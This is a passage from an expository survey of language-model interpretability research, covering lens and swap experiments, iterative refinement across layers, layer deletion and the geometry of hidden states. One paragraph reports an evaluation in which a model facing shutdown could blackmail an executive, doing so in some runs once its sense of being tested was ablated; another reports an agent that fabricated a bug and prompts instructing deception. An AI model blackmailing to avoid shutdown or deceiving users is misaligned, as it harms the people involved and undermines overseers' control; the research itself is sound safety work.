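If "spider" is a conclusion, the model should be able to use it for more than counting legs. Gurnee and colleagues tested this kind of reuse with sixteen types of question, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. They swapped the model's representation of one item for that of another, using the same method for every question. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's own summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that the currency became the yuan. It argues that if the model kept a separate copy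 of the country for each question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

However, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials overall, or 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but never for number words at normal strength. Months fell in between, and the swap rarely worked for animals, even though the case's opening example is a spider. The prompts also named the item, so the model did not have to infer it. The trials therefore test whether many operations can read the same state, but not whether the model reached that state by reasoning.

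A smaller experiment used a fact the model had to work out. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
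| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. Over eight passages, the first four kinds of answer changed to match the swap almost every time, while the last two hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, including those that did not depend on it. So a readable word in the J-space may play no part in what the model is doing at that moment, and researchers can tell whether it does only by swapping it.

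### What the model does without the J-space

Language models also use intermediate results that the lens does not show. To continue a text with fixed line lengths, a model must track how many characters are in the current line. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no numbers in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 did this task, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model had the count in each case, but the count appeared in the J-space only when a question required it.

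The same thing can happen when a model is told to do it. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence.

To test what depends on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, then ran the model on fourteen tasks. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words, so that removal would not simply prevent it from giving its answer. Even over the widest range of layers, removal had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, judging grammar, finding the odd one out or extracting answers from a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance on analogies,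 summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed.

School maths problems gave a more direct comparison, because the model could answer them either immediately or after writing out its working. Removing the J-space harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its working. The authors suggest that the written steps then hold the intermediate results instead, as one would expect if the J-space normally holds them.

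The two groups of tasks do not correspond exactly to reasoning and non-reasoning. Performance also fell on TriviaQA, a quiz that mostly tests factual knowledge, although the researchers elsewhere list one-step factual recall as something the model can do without the J-space. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need it. It would be circular to call a task "flexible" because it needs the J-space and then say that the J-space supports flexible thinking.

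Another experiment shows that the depth of a state can matter as much as its content. The prompt hinted at a concept, such as France, by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space barely affected the first task, but in the second it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. The early state therefore seems necessary for avoiding the word but not for saying it.

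### Unspoken judgements

Gurnee and colleagues also studied a case in which the intermediate state is a judgement about the situation rather than a step in a puzzle with a known answer. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. As the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 180 ordinary runs, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for about thirty words such as "fake", the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The judgement that the emails were fake was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, but not the main one, since the model usually still refused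 on ethical grounds.

The same researchers used training to test the link between what a model would say and how it acts. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect on the relevant principles, and trained it only on the text of the reflections. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. One test used 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report on its progress. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more prominent in the J-space. Removing 176 such words raised the score back to 0.22, but made no difference in the model before this training. The results were less clear in a second test, where the system prompt contained a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Removing the words undid only part of the improvement and also made the earlier model somewhat worse.

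A model might be able to explain its own answers if the states that drive its behaviour are also the ones it can report. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, replacing its internal representation of "soccer" with that of "rugby" changed its report. In a larger test, swapping the J-space part of a concept's representation brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the representation. But a model that can report a state may not be able to report how it reached that state. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), another of the invited responses, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache recall earlier work in which a Claude model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

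### Missing words and failed swaps

The Jacobian lens can show only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". They had Claude write short passages that each stopped just before a given word, averaged the model's hidden states at the end of those passages, and adjusted the result for how hidden states vary in general. When they used these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the hidden states during a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the nationality in the answer changed from Russian to German. The template lens worked about as well for longer words, while the Jacobian lens did steadily worse as words got longer. Like the tuned lens, however, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early.

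Missing vocabulary may also explain some of the failed swaps. A swap tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space beforehand. The model may have been computing with the concept elsewhere, or using a direction that the word's J-lens vector does not match. The researchers can't tell which is true of the number words. They measured the concept's strength before each swap, so the pattern is a prediction rather than an after-the-fact explanation. Still, it does not show that the model reasoned through the intended step in the 30% of two-step questions where the swap failed on the larger models.

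The J-space could still affect the answer substantially despite its small share of the variance. Variance measures how much hidden states change from one input to another, and a small change can decide an answer. However, when the researchers used J-lens vectors to draw an attribution graph of the sum, most of the influence on the output passed through parts of the hidden states that they could not label with the lens. This suggests that the J-space holds some of the model's results, while much of the computation that leads from one result to the next happens outside it.

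A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts fit together. The researchers note that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be in the J-space without revealing how the model connects them. The lens doesn't distinguish what a model takes to be true from what it is only imagining, either. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose in the lens, but the reading of a separate probe for the programming language, with its J-space part removed, hardly changed. In terms of Chalmers's distinction between concepts, propositions and attitudes, the lens identifies concepts, and the swaps provide indirect evidence that the model has attached the right concept to the animal in the question.

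A conclusion should also settle a question, and there is some evidence that these states do. Global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, describes the mind as many specialised processes that share information through a small common store. They argue that in the brain, information enters this store all at once or not at all, and they asked whether the same was true of the model. Gurnee and colleagues responded by feeding the model mixtures of the vectors for two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In the early layers, the hidden state followed the proportions of the mixture. From around layer 38, it was close to one country or the other, with little in between. The rest of the hidden state did the same slightly later, so this behaviour is not unique to the J-space.

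The J-space can hold fewer separate ideas than the figure of 25 vectors suggests. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were present at any time across all the layers, and one or two at a single layer. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the many active words often describe different aspects of one idea. The model can still chain ideas, as in the sum, because each layer can use a result from the layer before.

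### How unified the J-space is

In the third invited commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some states are available for both reasoning and report, but doubt that the experiments have yet shown a single connected system. The states might become available through several unrelated mechanisms, some useful for arithmetic and others for writing stories. This distinction matters for reasoning because later steps in a chain of thought have to depend on earlier ones. They count the swaps and the sum as evidence that this happens.

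They are more cautious about the evidence from the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, and that certain attention heads specialise in copying these vectors from one position to another. But the method selects directions that affect the output, so large effects on the layers in between would not be surprising. This objection is weaker for the swaps, because the model had to produce a specific new answer and not just a different one.

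Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling and says that he has replicated the core claims on Qwen, which makes it unlikely that they are a quirk of Anthropic's models. He is less sure about the details, and regards the J-space as a rough approximation to whatever the model actually uses. His example shows why a stored fact need not be a step in reasoning. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and other facts before the text calls for any of them. "Basketball" becomes part of a line of reasoning only if something later selects and uses it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that how a model selects what to put in the J-space is still unknown.

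## The view that layers refine a single estimate

A model could also get from "webs" to "eight" without reaching any conclusion in between. An early layer might make numbers more likely than other words, a middle layer might make "six" and "eight" the most likely, and later layers might shift the remaining probability to "eight". On this view, the hidden state is a rough version of the answer that becomes more finished in later layers. Researchers call this process iterative inference or iterative refinement.

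### Layers that a network can do without

The view began with image classifiers. In older designs, each layer replaces its input with a new vector. In a residual network, or ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does:

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argued that the behaviour of ResNets did not fit the common assumption that each layer of a deep network builds more abstract features out of those in the layer before. They cite experiments by Andreas Veit and colleagues in which networks sorted images into ten classes. Removing any layer from a 15-layer network of the older kind raised its error to about 90%, no better than guessing, but removing a layer from a ResNet did little harm. Veit and colleagues also shuffled layers within a 110-layer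 ResNet, and many of the new orders raised the error only slightly. The network should have failed if each layer had depended on the features built by the layer before it.

A ResNet's blocks are grouped into a few stages, and the size of the vectors changes between stages. Greff and colleagues proposed that all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features. If so, the difference between a feature's value after a given block and its value at the end of the stage should average zero over many images, and the spread of that difference should shrink from block to block. In a 50-layer ResNet tested on 5,000 images, the spread shrank within each stage. The average was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, but in the last stage the values were too low. Greff and colleagues still expect each stage to begin a new level of representation, so their version of the view allows for a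 few steps.

### Why training favours moves downhill

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a mathematical reason to expect refinement. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Its gradient, ∂L/∂h, points in the direction in latent space in which the loss rises fastest. If a block adds a small vector f(h) to the state, then to a first approximation

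L(h + f(h)) ≈ L(h) + f(h)·∂L/∂h

Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the block adds (−0.2, 0.3). The loss changes by about (−0.2 × 0.5) + (0.3 × −1) = −0.4. Repeating the approximation for every block gives

L(h_final) ≈ L(h_0) + the sum over blocks of f_l(h_(l−1))·∂L/∂h_(l−1)

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it tends to make each block's output point against the gradient. Each block then works like a step of gradient descent, the usual method for training a network's weights, but it changes the hidden state instead of the weights. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it suits the later blocks better than the first ones, which in some ResNets added a vector up to twice as long as the hidden state.

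Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction with cosine similarity, which is −1 when two vectors point in opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between a block's output and the gradient was negative throughout their ResNets, and about −0.1 for the last block of a 110-layer network. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeats the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, and reports a negative similarity at least 95% of the time at every layer. The magnitude of the similarity never exceeded 0.05, but random pairs of vectors with the same number of dimensions almost never had a similarity as low as −0.0006.

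The layers' updates do tend to lower the loss, but most of each update is perpendicular to the gradient. With a cosine of −0.05, only 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest could be noise or information for later layers.

The derivation also allows one layer to write something that only helps because a later layer uses it. Suppose one layer writes "spider" and the next uses it to write "eight". Writing "spider" would not improve the answer if the output map were applied immediately, so the first layer contributes nothing to the sum. The second contributes a large negative term, so training still favours the pair. If we trace the gradient back through the second layer, writing "spider" also moves the state in a direction that lowers the loss. We would therefore expect negative cosines from a chain of steps as well as from refinement.

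Another experiment by Jastrzębski and colleagues fits refinement better. They ran the last block of the 110-layer ResNet an extra 20 times, scaling down its output to keep the state from growing too large. Accuracy on borderline test images, where a small change in probability would flip the answer, rose from 43% to 53%. Repeating the same adjustment can improve an estimate, whereas there is no obvious reason to draw the same conclusion 21 times. But there were only about 51 borderline images, so the network got only about five more right, and the loss on the test images as a whole went up.

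### Predictions that converge with depth

The tuned lens applies this picture to language models. It adds a trained matrix A_l and vector b_l to the logit lens at each layer:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l·h_l + b_l))

The researchers keep the model's weights fixed and adjust A_l and b_l until the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Applying the lens at every layer gives a series of next-token predictions that tends to converge smoothly on the model's final prediction. After "It was the best of times", the lens gave very confident predictions from the early layers of Pythia 12B, probably because the model had memorised the passage. Predictions also tended to settle at later layers for examples that a model took longer to learn in training.

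A correction trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a small loss of accuracy. This suggests that neighbouring layers store similar information in a similar format, as the refinement view predicts.

The convergence itself is weaker evidence, because the lens is trained to predict the final answer at every layer, even in a model that works through intermediate results. The early predictions are not just an artefact of the lens, though, since removing the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. The model uses information that favours the answer early on, but it may use other information too.

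### A constant factor at each layer

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how quickly image classifiers pull the classes apart. Let SS_w describe how widely the hidden states of each class spread around their own average, and SS_b how widely the class averages spread around the overall average. Their measure is

D = Tr(SS_w · SS_b⁺)

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. D is large when the classes overlap. In trained networks, it falls by roughly the same factor ρ at every layer:

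D_l ≈ ρ^l · D_0

In a 20-layer network trained on pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18% of the remaining overlap. D halved every ln 2 / ln(1/0.818) ≈ 3.45 layers, and after 19 layers it was about 2% of its original value.

He and Su also found this steady progress, which looks like refinement, in networks without residual connections. These included VGG networks, the same family as the 15-layer network that failed when it lost any one layer. Classes can thus separate at a constant rate even when every layer depends on the one before. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) derives similar behaviour for networks with no non-linear functions. Since a single layer could replace such a network, the pattern is poor evidence for any particular series of steps. The law describes how quickly classes separate, which is compatible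 with both views.

*A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He and Su, 2024) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and other language models. He and Su number the tokens in the vocabulary, use linear regression to predict the next token's number from the hidden state, and measure the share of the variance that remains unexplained. Each layer multiplies this share by a nearly constant factor. For GPT-1 the factor is about 0.993, so the unexplained share falls by only about 7% across its twelve layers. The measure is also odd, because tokens with neighbouring numbers need not be related in meaning. He and Su infer that a model has half its predictive ability at its middle layer, but experiments that decode the predictions themselves suggest otherwise.

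### Deleting and swapping a language model's layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped adjacent ones. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token without retraining. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. But removing or moving the first layer severely damaged performance, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

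This rules out a strict chain in which every layer uses the previous layer's conclusion, but it might not rule out a chain with a few steps, several layers apart. The researchers also averaged over a million tokens of ordinary text, most of which need no intermediate result. Csordás and colleagues point out that earlier studies of layer skipping and swapping all found mathematics to be an exception. In one, removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a general knowledge test but a larger effect on maths problems.

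Lad and colleagues suggest that layers do different jobs, in four overlapping stages. The earliest layers join tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features from the context. Around the middle, the model begins to turn these features into predictions for the next token, combining contributions from many neurons. The last layers sharpen the result by suppressing features and words that no longer matter. Using the logit lens, the researchers found very little progress towards the final prediction in the first half of the model, although earlier studies had found that probes for other properties improve most there. So the first half seems to produce something other than a guess about the next word, even if the second half refines such a guess.

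### Whether harder questions use more layers

Within a single pass, only later layers can use a layer's result. If a model solves problems in steps, a problem with more steps should therefore need more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this prediction, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

They first skipped one layer at a time on school maths problems and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them considerably. Apart from a few at the very top, layers in the second half had little effect on one another and almost none on later tokens, but they still mattered for the token the model was about to produce. This fits a final phase in which many layers adjust one prediction more or less independently.

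To compare easy and hard questions, they calculated a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in factual questions, although they had only 20 examples at each level. In another test, they replaced one token's hidden state with an uninformative average, at one layer after another. All the numbers in a sum mattered about equally until the middle of the model and hardly at all afterwards. If the model had worked through the sum in order, the numbers it needed last should have stayed important for longest. The result for two-step factual questions was less clear.

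Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models do not break problems into parts and combine the results, which is a stronger claim than these tests support. The replacement test shows the depth at which the rest of the model stops depending on a token's own hidden state. A model could copy every number to the final position at the same depth and then combine them there in order. A constant depth score is also compatible with a short sequence of steps at fixed layers.

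Written answers complicate this further because a model can use more tokens on a harder problem instead of more layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) therefore restricts answers in its relational reasoning task to a single token, so the whole computation has to fit into one forward pass.

To find out what larger models do with their extra layers, Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the share of layers that contribute substantially stays about the same as models grow. That share did not rise significantly in models trained to imitate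 the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and it was similar for everyday language tasks and competition maths. These findings count against the idea that deeper models perform more steps in sequence, but they don't show whether the smaller models perform any steps at all.

The lack of extra steps also doesn't prove that a model is refining an estimate. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes composition, smooth refinement and ensemble averaging, and finds that most layers of language models behave most like ensemble averaging. In ensemble averaging, many layers make similar corrections and their errors partly cancel, as when someone measures a table several times and takes the mean. The measurements don't have to build on one another. Averaging would explain why swapping layers does so little harm, and it suggests that "a running guess" may be too orderly a description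 of what most layers do.

The behaviour may also depend on training. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, the models used more layers for the later steps of a calculation. The researchers mostly did not see this when they fine-tuned a Llama model.

### Adding three numbers

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) looked for partial sums directly. They fine-tuned the twelve-layer GPT-2 small until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. At each layer, they then searched for a 256-dimensional part of the hidden states that held a particular quantity, and copied that part from one run into another.

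Suppose the model is adding 2 + 3 + 4 and the copied part comes from a run on 5 + 1 + 8. The new answer depends on what that part holds.

| Quantity in the copied part | Predicted answer | Where the model's answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 | Reliably up to layer 4 |
| Sum of the first two | 6 + 4 = 10 | Some of the time between layers 4 and 11 |
| Sum of the last two | 2 + 9 = 11 | Less often than for the first two |
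| Sum of all three | 14 | At every layer |

The last row is weak evidence about the early layers, because copying all the information about the three numbers would give 14 whether or not the model had added them yet. Between the early layers and layer 11, the separate numbers faded gradually, and no partial sum ever accounted for all the answers. By layer 11, only the full sum was left. If the model had always added the first two numbers and then the third, the second row should have held almost every time at some layer.

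This is some of the best evidence for gradual change, but an average can hide sudden steps. If the swap works for 60% of sums at some layer, the model may be partway through every sum, or it may have finished the first addition in 60% of them. Pîslar and colleagues favour the second explanation. A description that allowed the model to hold a partial sum for some inputs but not others accounted for more of its behaviour at every level of accuracy they required.

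### Steps within a refinement

People who think that models reason in steps can accept much of this evidence but still argue that the steps occur in only some layers. Jastrzębski and colleagues themselves found that the early blocks of a ResNet tend to build new representations, while the later blocks refine them.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, report that the middle layers of language models do the equivalent work. They gave Qwen3-8B sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. They trained probes on what each layer added to the residual stream for one set of words, then tested the probes on the other set. The probes identified the pattern best in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to recover. A layer that replaces particular words with a general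 pattern does more than refine an estimate of the next word.

They also scored attention heads by whether they seemed to combine information or merely preserve it. The combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In another model, Gemma 3 12B, removing the combining heads lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks more than removing random heads did, and removing the preserving heads lowered it least. The scores measure only how strongly each head responds over time, so they don't show what the heads combine. But the results suggest that averaging over all layers, or over ordinary text, could miss the places where steps occur.

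The two views therefore conflict only if refinement is meant to explain every layer and every prediction. The sum from the previous section is the hardest case for refinement, because a running estimate of the answer would not explain why the effect of swapping in 63 depended on which intermediate result it replaced.

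## How the shape of the representations changes from layer to layer

The evidence for both views so far comes from experiments where researchers looked for something specific, such as a word, a prediction or a partial sum. Researchers can also study hidden states without choosing a concept first. They run a model on thousands of inputs and save one hidden state per input at each layer. The states from each layer form a cloud of points in latent space, and researchers can compare the clouds' shapes. If every layer did the same kind of work, we might expect the shape to change steadily in one direction. If the direction changed partway through, that would suggest that different layers do different jobs.

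The most studied property of the cloud of hidden states is its intrinsic dimension. A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Similarly, each hidden state may consist of 4,096 numbers, but across the cloud those numbers may vary in only a few dozen independent ways.

### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

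The usual estimator, TwoNN, comes from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point i, it takes the distance r₁ to the nearest other point and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and computes the ratio

μ_i = r₂ / r₁

Suppose that the points near i are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around i. The ratio exceeds μ only if that neighbour lies in the smaller ball of radius r₂/μ, which has a fraction μ^(−d) of the volume. So

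P(ratio > μ) = μ^(−d)

When points lie along a line, half of them have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, only about one point in a thousand does. The ratio of the two distances is therefore usually close to 1 in high-dimensional clouds. The density of the points doesn't affect this, as long as it is roughly constant out to the second neighbour.

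The corresponding probability density is f(μ) = d·μ^(−(d+1)). Treating the N ratios as independent, the logarithm of their joint probability is

N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μ_i

This is largest when its derivative with respect to d, N/d − Σ ln μ_i, is zero, which gives the estimate

d = N / Σ ln μ_i

For example, suppose five points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0. Their logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.262, 0.405 and 0.693, which add up to 1.639. The estimate is 5/1.639, or about 3.05. If the last ratio were 4.0, the estimate would fall to 2.14.

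Because a few large ratios can change the estimate so much, Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10% and fit a straight line to the distribution of the rest. In a test on 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, the fit estimated a dimension of 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without the largest ratios. For a rolled-up sheet, the estimate was 2.01 either way.

The estimated dimension also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Their estimate was 2 when they used random samples of about 1,000 points. It rose with larger samples because the nearest neighbours were closer together, so noise made up more of the distance between them. Researchers therefore repeat the measurement at several scales and look for a range where the estimate stays about the same.

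### Comparing layers and measuring compression

Two layers can have the same intrinsic dimension but arrange the inputs quite differently. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the arrangements. For N inputs, let K be an N-by-N table of how similar each pair of hidden states is at one layer, and L the same table for another layer. In the simplest version, the similarity of two states is their dot product. After centring both tables so that their rows and columns average zero,

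CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC multiplies the matching entries of two tables and adds up the results, leaving aside a constant factor that cancels. A CKA of 1 means that the two layers have the same pattern of similarities, and 0 means that the patterns are unrelated. The layers can have different numbers of dimensions because both tables are N by N.

If each state is a single number, this version of CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose three inputs have the states −1, 0 and 1 at one layer. If the next layer turns them into −10, 0 and 10, CKA is 1. If it turns them into 1, −2 and 1, CKA is 0, even though the second layer computed its states from the first by the rule 3x² − 2. A low CKA therefore shows that a layer has rearranged its inputs, but its states may still depend entirely on them.

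Entropy measures how evenly the cloud spreads over different directions. In *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), the hidden states are the rows of a matrix Z, and λ_i are the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which give the amount of spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If p_i is the share of the total in direction i, the entropy is

S = −Σ p_i ln p_i

If the spread is divided equally among four directions, S is ln 4, or 1.39, and e^S gives 4 effective directions. If one direction has 97% of the spread and three others have 1% each, S is 0.17 and e^S gives about 1.2. Low entropy means the layer has compressed the cloud into a few directions. This entropy does not concern any particular property of the input, unlike the information a probe measures.

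### The rise and fall in image classifiers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 networks that sort photographs into about a thousand categories. They used 500 images from each of seven categories and averaged the estimates. In the VGG and ResNet families, the dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about a third of the way through the network, then fell steadily towards the output.

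The researchers then estimated the dimension of the representations in the last hidden layer, using about 2,000 training images from all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in the older AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension tended to make fewer mistakes on new images, and the correlation between dimension and error was 0.94.

The fall in dimension over the later layers seems to come from learning something general. In a VGG network with random weights, the dimension stayed nearly constant from layer to layer. Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. It made no errors on the training images, but the dimension of its representations grew in the second half of the network instead of shrinking.

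The early rise in dimension may only reflect the first layers removing irrelevant differences between inputs, such as brightness. When the researchers added a random amount of brightness to each digit image, the dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3, because brightness now dominated the distances between images. In a network trained on these images, the dimension rose and then fell across the layers, whereas the same network trained on the original digits showed no initial rise. The first layers had apparently removed the differences in brightness, so the other differences contributed to the measured dimension again. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) notes that stretching a cloud of points far enough along one coordinate makes it measure as one-dimensional, whatever its original dimension.

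The low-dimensional clouds were curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18, but the cloud extended through so many directions that it took about 200 principal components to account for 90% of the variance. The estimate doesn't identify the roughly 18 quantities that vary along the cloud, so researchers have to label the inputs to tie a curve to a particular variable.

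### Transformers for proteins, images and text

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar rise in transformers trained without labels. The study covered ESM-2, which fills in missing amino acids in proteins, and Image GPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel. In three sizes of ESM-2, the dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network, then settled between 5 and 7 before rising again near the output. In Image GPT, it peaked at 25 to 32 and fell to a low of about 22, then rose to a second, shallower peak in the two larger versions.

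Valeriani and colleagues measured the share of each state's nearest neighbours that had the same label, to find where the models grouped inputs by meaning. For proteins with a distant common ancestor, the share reached about 0.8 on the low-dimension plateau but fell to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images, it was also highest where the dimension was low, 40% of the way through the network. The researchers compare the models to autoencoders, which compress their input into an abstract summary and then rebuild the details from it.

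Language models seem to follow a different pattern. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) examined the hidden state at the last token in five models of about 7 billion parameters, using 20-token extracts from books, web text and Wikipedia. The intrinsic dimension of these states was in the tens, although each state contains 4,096 numbers. In four of the models, the peak in dimension began at around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

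Probes for abstract properties, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or made sense, reached or came close to their best accuracy during the peak in dimensionality. Probes for the text's length and particular words got worse. The researchers also took each text's nearest neighbour at one layer and checked how it ranked among the neighbours at another. Texts that were close together at the peak were often far apart at the first layer, but many were also close together at the peak of a different model. The high-dimensional phase thus coincides with a change from encoding the wording of a text to encoding something more abstract, which several models represent in similar ways.

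Across fifteen combinations of model and text collection, an earlier peak in intrinsic dimension tended to accompany better next-word prediction (the start of the peak had a rank correlation of 0.65 with average next-word surprisal). Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that finishes analysing its input sooner has more layers left to refine its prediction. With only five models, the correlation could also reflect other differences between them. A follow-up, *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024), found that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension also tended to better predict people's brain activity as they processed language.

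Cheng and colleagues link abstraction to high dimension, whereas Valeriani and colleagues link it to the low point that follows. Two differences in method could explain the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the states of all the tokens in a sequence, and they relied on nearest neighbours, which share a label only if that label has a large effect on overall distance. A trained probe can use one relevant direction and ignore the rest, so it can work even when the states vary in many other ways. The type of data does not fully explain the disagreement, because Valeriani and colleagues also found in a preliminary test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 that neighbours were most likely to share a label, in this case the sentiment of a sentence, at a low point in the dimension.

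### Useful middle layers and mathematical problems

Skean and colleagues tested which layers of several kinds of language model give the most useful summary of a text, using 32 tasks such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. The best layer was often near the middle, and it scored 2 to 16 percentage points higher than the last layer on average. This suggests that the last layers lose some general information about the text as the model prepares to predict the next word. The tasks don't require multi-step reasoning, so the results don't show whether the middle layers contain any.

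In models that predict the next token, Skean and colleagues also found a "compression valley", a dip in entropy around the middle layers. The dip was milder in BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. The valley and the high-dimensional peak can occur in the same layer because they can be measured on different sets of points. Entropy can measure how far apart the tokens within a single text are, while Cheng and colleagues measured differences between texts. A layer could bring the tokens of each text closer together while moving different texts further apart.

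The choice of points also matters when researchers measure a model's states as it solves a problem. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 50 school maths problems and saved the hidden states for up to the first 30 tokens of each answer. They estimated the dimension with an extension of TwoNN that uses the 20 nearest neighbours, and found that it fell in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues had usually found a peak. However, Zhang and colleagues had at most 1,500 states per layer, and states from the same answer are not independent. Many of a state's 20 neighbours could come from the same answer, so the estimate may partly describe the path of one answer rather than the variety of problems. Thirty tokens may also cover little more than the opening of a solution.

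*Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) instead treats each answer as its own cloud and follows it for up to 15,000 tokens. This captures much more of the reasoning, but the dimension then describes how much the model's state moves during an answer, so it cannot be compared directly with the dimension of a cloud with one point per text.

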